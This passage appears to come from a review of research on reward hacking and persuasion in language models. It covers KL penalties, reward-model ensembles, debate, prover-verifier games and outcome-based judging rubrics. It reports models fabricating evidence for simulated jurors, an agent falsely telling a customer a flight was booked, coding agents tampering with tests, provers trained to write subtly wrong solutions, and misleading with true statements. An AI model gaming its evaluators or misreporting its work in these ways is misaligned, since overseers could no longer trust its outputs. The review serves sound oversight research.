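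These doubts affect some of Wei and colleagues' findings more than others. Whether fabrication would persuade real jurors depends on how closely the simulated juror resembles them. The finding that the model fabricated evidence doesn't depend on that resemblance, because the note and the video aren't in the evidence it was given. A company that trained a sales assistant on simulated customers to save money on human testers could end up with one that invents product features, even if real customers didn't find the inventions especially convincing.

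Real customers could also learn from experience, as Jones and colleagues' participants did when given feedback. But Wei and colleagues' juror carried nothing over from one case to the next, so a fabrication in one trial never hurt the prosecutor's chances in later ones.

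## Methods that tie convincing answers to correct ones

The simplest way to keep a model from gaming a score is to optimise the model less for that score. Developers can also give the judge better evidence, have an opponent challenge the model's answers, replace the judge with an automatic check, or restrict what the model may say. Researchers have tested all of these methods. Most help somewhat, but a model can game each of them.

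### Stopping sooner

The usual way to limit optimisation in RLHF is the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how the training program compares each token's probability under the trained model with its probability under the original one. A token whose probability has risen from 1% to 50% adds a penalty of $\beta \ln 50$, about $3.9\beta$, and the reward for the whole answer has to outweigh the total penalty.

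The penalty limits how far a model moves, but not in which direction. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, it did no better than early stopping. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors and also holds back real improvements. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely if those errors are heavy-tailed.

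A more targeted approach is to keep the model close to the kind of text the reward model has learned from. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that this avoided over-optimisation even at distances from the starting model where an ordinary KL penalty had already failed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically making the current model the new reference for the penalty worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. But with each reset, any earlier gaming becomes part of the reference, so someone still has to check the answers against the ground truth during training.

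### Five reward models with the same blind spot

A developer can also train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores. Suppose each of five reward models overrates one bad answer in ten. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate only one in 100,000 bad answers, so a developer who uses the lowest score is well protected. The protection is much weaker if the errors have a common cause.

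Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five separately pretrained language models. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. A larger reward model rated the summaries picked by averaging the scores of five models with different pretraining above the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the five shared their pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

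Averaging did not remove every error. When the team trained an assistant on the ensemble's score, the share of answers that looked like lists rose from about 8% to about 50%. Human raters hadn't favoured lists, which were equally common among the answers they preferred and rejected. In a summarising task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when far from their training data, so disagreement among them can't be used to detect these errors.

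*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Combining the scores cautiously removed over-optimisation from best-of-*n* selection, and did the same in reinforcement learning when a small KL penalty was added. However, the preference labels came from another model, and real human preferences may be harder to capture. Some of the newer designs that *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews save money by building the members on a shared base model. Judging by the results for shared pretraining, this probably makes the members' errors more alike.

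### Better evidence for the judge

Many judges in earlier experiments did badly because they couldn't check what they read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about a story that the judge couldn't see, and a simple program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. The text outside the quotations helped whichever model was defending the wrong answer.

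The program checks that quoted words are in the story, but not that they support the argument, so a model can still quote out of context. AI judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

A second model can act as a critic when nobody can check an answer by matching text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles and defend its solutions. A copy of the strong model then agreed or disagreed with each solution and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic lowered the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five model pairs they tried, with little change in how often the judge rejected correct ones. The first critique provided nearly all of the benefit,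 and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked much less itself once it had the critic's opinion. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train the critics. A critic rewarded for changing the judge's mind might learn to invent faults, and earlier studies found that even without such a reward, AI critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

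### A rubric written from recorded outcomes

A developer can also improve the judge's instructions. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) is about AI judges that read a record of what an agent did and decide whether it succeeded. These judges often pass a failed run because the agent's closing message sounds confident.

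The method starts with a general rubric and a set of runs whose real outcomes are known. The judge uses the rubric to mark a batch of runs. A language model then reads the runs the judge got wrong, together with their real outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. After many rounds, the researchers keep the version that brings the judge's marks closest to the real outcomes on a separate set of runs.

Of 62 new customer-service runs, 52 had failed. The general rubric passed 9 of these failures, and the new one passed 6. In one of the three failures that only the new rubric caught, the agent told the customer that the flight was booked, although the booking system had returned an error about the payment.

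The number of over-credited failures fell by a third, from 9 to 6, though Quinn and colleagues describe this as "roughly half as often". The fall is also weak evidence that the rubric is better, because the two rubrics disagreed on only those three runs. If they were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same rubric a quarter of the time. Both rubrics recognised only 2 of the 10 successful runs. On a shopping task, the number of failures passed fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

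The idea may still be sound, since a rubric based on outcomes is tied to the target in a way that a rubric based on impressions isn't. But Quinn and colleagues used the rubric only to grade finished runs. An agent trained to satisfy it could learn to produce the signs of success that the rubric rewards, much as the model trained on medical rubrics kept gaining rubric marks while its test score fell.

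### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge would have missed. The proposal assumes that defending a lie against an informed opponent is harder than defending the truth.

Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, and a judge who couldn't see the story chose between them. For comparison, some judges heard from a single advisor, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The best arguments came from GPT-4-Turbo, with another model picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

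| Help for the judge | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One advisor | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

The more important result is that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisors became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' persuasiveness by using different models and different numbers of drafts, and they selected drafts only for how well they would persuade.

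Debate is the main counterexample to the claim that optimising text to persuade makes it less truthful. As an invented example, suppose the evidence for the right answer is worth 2 points, the evidence for the wrong answer is worth 1, and a judge believes any lone advisor whose case scores above 1.5. The judge then believes honest advisors and rejects misleading ones. If optimisation makes every case 1 point more persuasive, the judge believes both kinds, and is right only half the time if they are equally common. In a debate, both sides gain the same point, so the right answer still wins by 3 to 2.

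The actual result was better, because the advantage of arguing for the truth grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and fewer fake ones, which favours the right answer because a story contains more support for it. The persuaders in the political experiments had no opponent, and nobody marked which of their claims were genuine. Jones and colleagues also studied advisors who worked alone. They found that truth had a smaller advantage with AI advisors than with human ones, and suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

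The result is limited because the trend comes from AI judges and choosing among 16 drafts is fairly mild optimisation, at about 1.8 nats per argument. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story. Because the judges couldn't see the text, some of the benefit probably came from debaters revealing relevant passages rather than exposing bad arguments.

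### Debate under training and without hidden text

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates about the same kind of stories, rather than only choosing among drafts. They used a version of GPT-4 as the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. When they instead trained a model to persuade as a lone advisor, it convinced the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

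After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the advisor quoted about 70% fewer, though the advisor's figure is uncertain. Nearly everything the advisor quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debater's gains carried over to a different judge much better than the advisor's did, which suggests that the advisor had partly learned the quirks of its own judge.

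Rebuttals seem to have added little. Judges were right 68% of the time with one advisor, 75% when they read two advisors' speeches side by side, and 77% with a debate, so most of the gain came from seeing both cases. An opponent may still matter during training, because it makes unsupported claims less rewarding.

Results are more mixed when no text is hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advisor made no significant difference. The improvement from debate is substantial, but random guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

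AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A group of AI judges did no better. In separate experiments, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that a single advisor helped AI judges more than a debate did when the advisor was right, but harmed them far more when it was wrong.

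Debate's adversarial format may be a problem for weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, and the stronger judges did about 3% worse.

Debaters can also learn to game the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. But in another study they cite, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. A debater could also make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw, or can't explain it to the judge.

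### Solutions a weaker reader can check

A correct answer can also fail to convince. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

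The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The verifier learns to score how likely a solution is to be correct by training on solutions known to be right or wrong. The prover is told either to be helpful, which means writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or to be sneaky, which means writing incorrect solutions that convince it.

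In the version that worked best, any solution that the verifier scores below the batch average gets a reward of −1. A solution scoring 2 points above the average earns a helpful prover +2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. For a sneaky prover, those two rewards are swapped. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so it learns from the ones that fooled the previous verifier.

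Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably than in early rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a *legibility tax*.

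They also ran the experiment with a reward only for convincing the verifier. In each round, they let training continue until accuracy fell below 20%, which it often did. This is the strong version of Goodhart's law in written answers, measured against the ground truth. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally delayed the collapse, and with some larger verifiers, eventually no collapse occurred during a full run. The solutions showed no sign of becoming easier for people to judge, but that part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

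How well the game works depends on the size of the verifier. It worked with a verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when that fell to a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

The method needs a known answer to every training problem, and the study covered only one fairly easy set of problems. The method also produces a model that is good at writing subtly wrong solutions. In the same flawed pilot, contractors found these solutions harder to spot as the rounds went on.

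### Replacing the judge

Tone doesn't affect program tests or proof checkers such as Lean, but these check only part of what people want. Kirchner and colleagues' first model gave correct answers that nobody could follow, and Moshkovitz complained that the certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had the same problem. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what they intended. Coding agents sometimes tamper with tests or exploit gaps in them.

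Most writing has no such check. Elasky and colleagues note that AI systems have made less progress in areas such as creative writing and experimental design, where training still relies heavily on human experts or other models' ratings. A developer can automatically check parts of an essay, such as its arithmetic or whether its references exist. Training on these checks rewards the model for getting those parts right, but not for making a sound argument or including what matters.

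A model can also satisfy an accuracy check by saying less. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write news summaries, using other models' predictions of whether the article supported the summary as the reward. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because a vague sentence is less likely to contradict the article. The political persuaders instead made more claims than they could get right. A developer could reward both accuracy and detail, but would have to decide how much weight to give each, and a bad choice would bring back one problem or the other.

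### Telling the model to be accurate

The last method restricts the speaker without changing the judge. Costello and colleagues asked each of their 3,996 participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, and the participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to an automatic fact-check. The table shows the first three of the four experiments, all with GPT-4o.

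| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Adding the instruction cut its success at promoting them by roughly two-thirds and had no clear effect on debunking.

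The instruction worked partly by stopping the model from promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because the facts it presented led it to argue against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect.

Much of what remained was probably paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A model can mention a real government cover-up, leave out the context and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. A fact-checker who checks each claim may find nothing to correct. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the standard model raised belief by 11.5 points, and the model told to be accurate raised it by 5.1.

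False beliefs were easier to reverse. After hearing the case for a theory, people in the first experiment learned that the model had misled them, then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory ended up 5.8 points lower than before the experiment, but this method helps only if someone provides the correction.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a similar restriction into a model, where a user's instructions are less likely to remove it.

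None of these experiments trained a model to be more persuasive while the instruction was in place. In the closest case, Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, a penalty for dishonesty worked better than guidance alone. A developer who trains a model to persuade would therefore need to reward accuracy as well as ask for it in the prompt.
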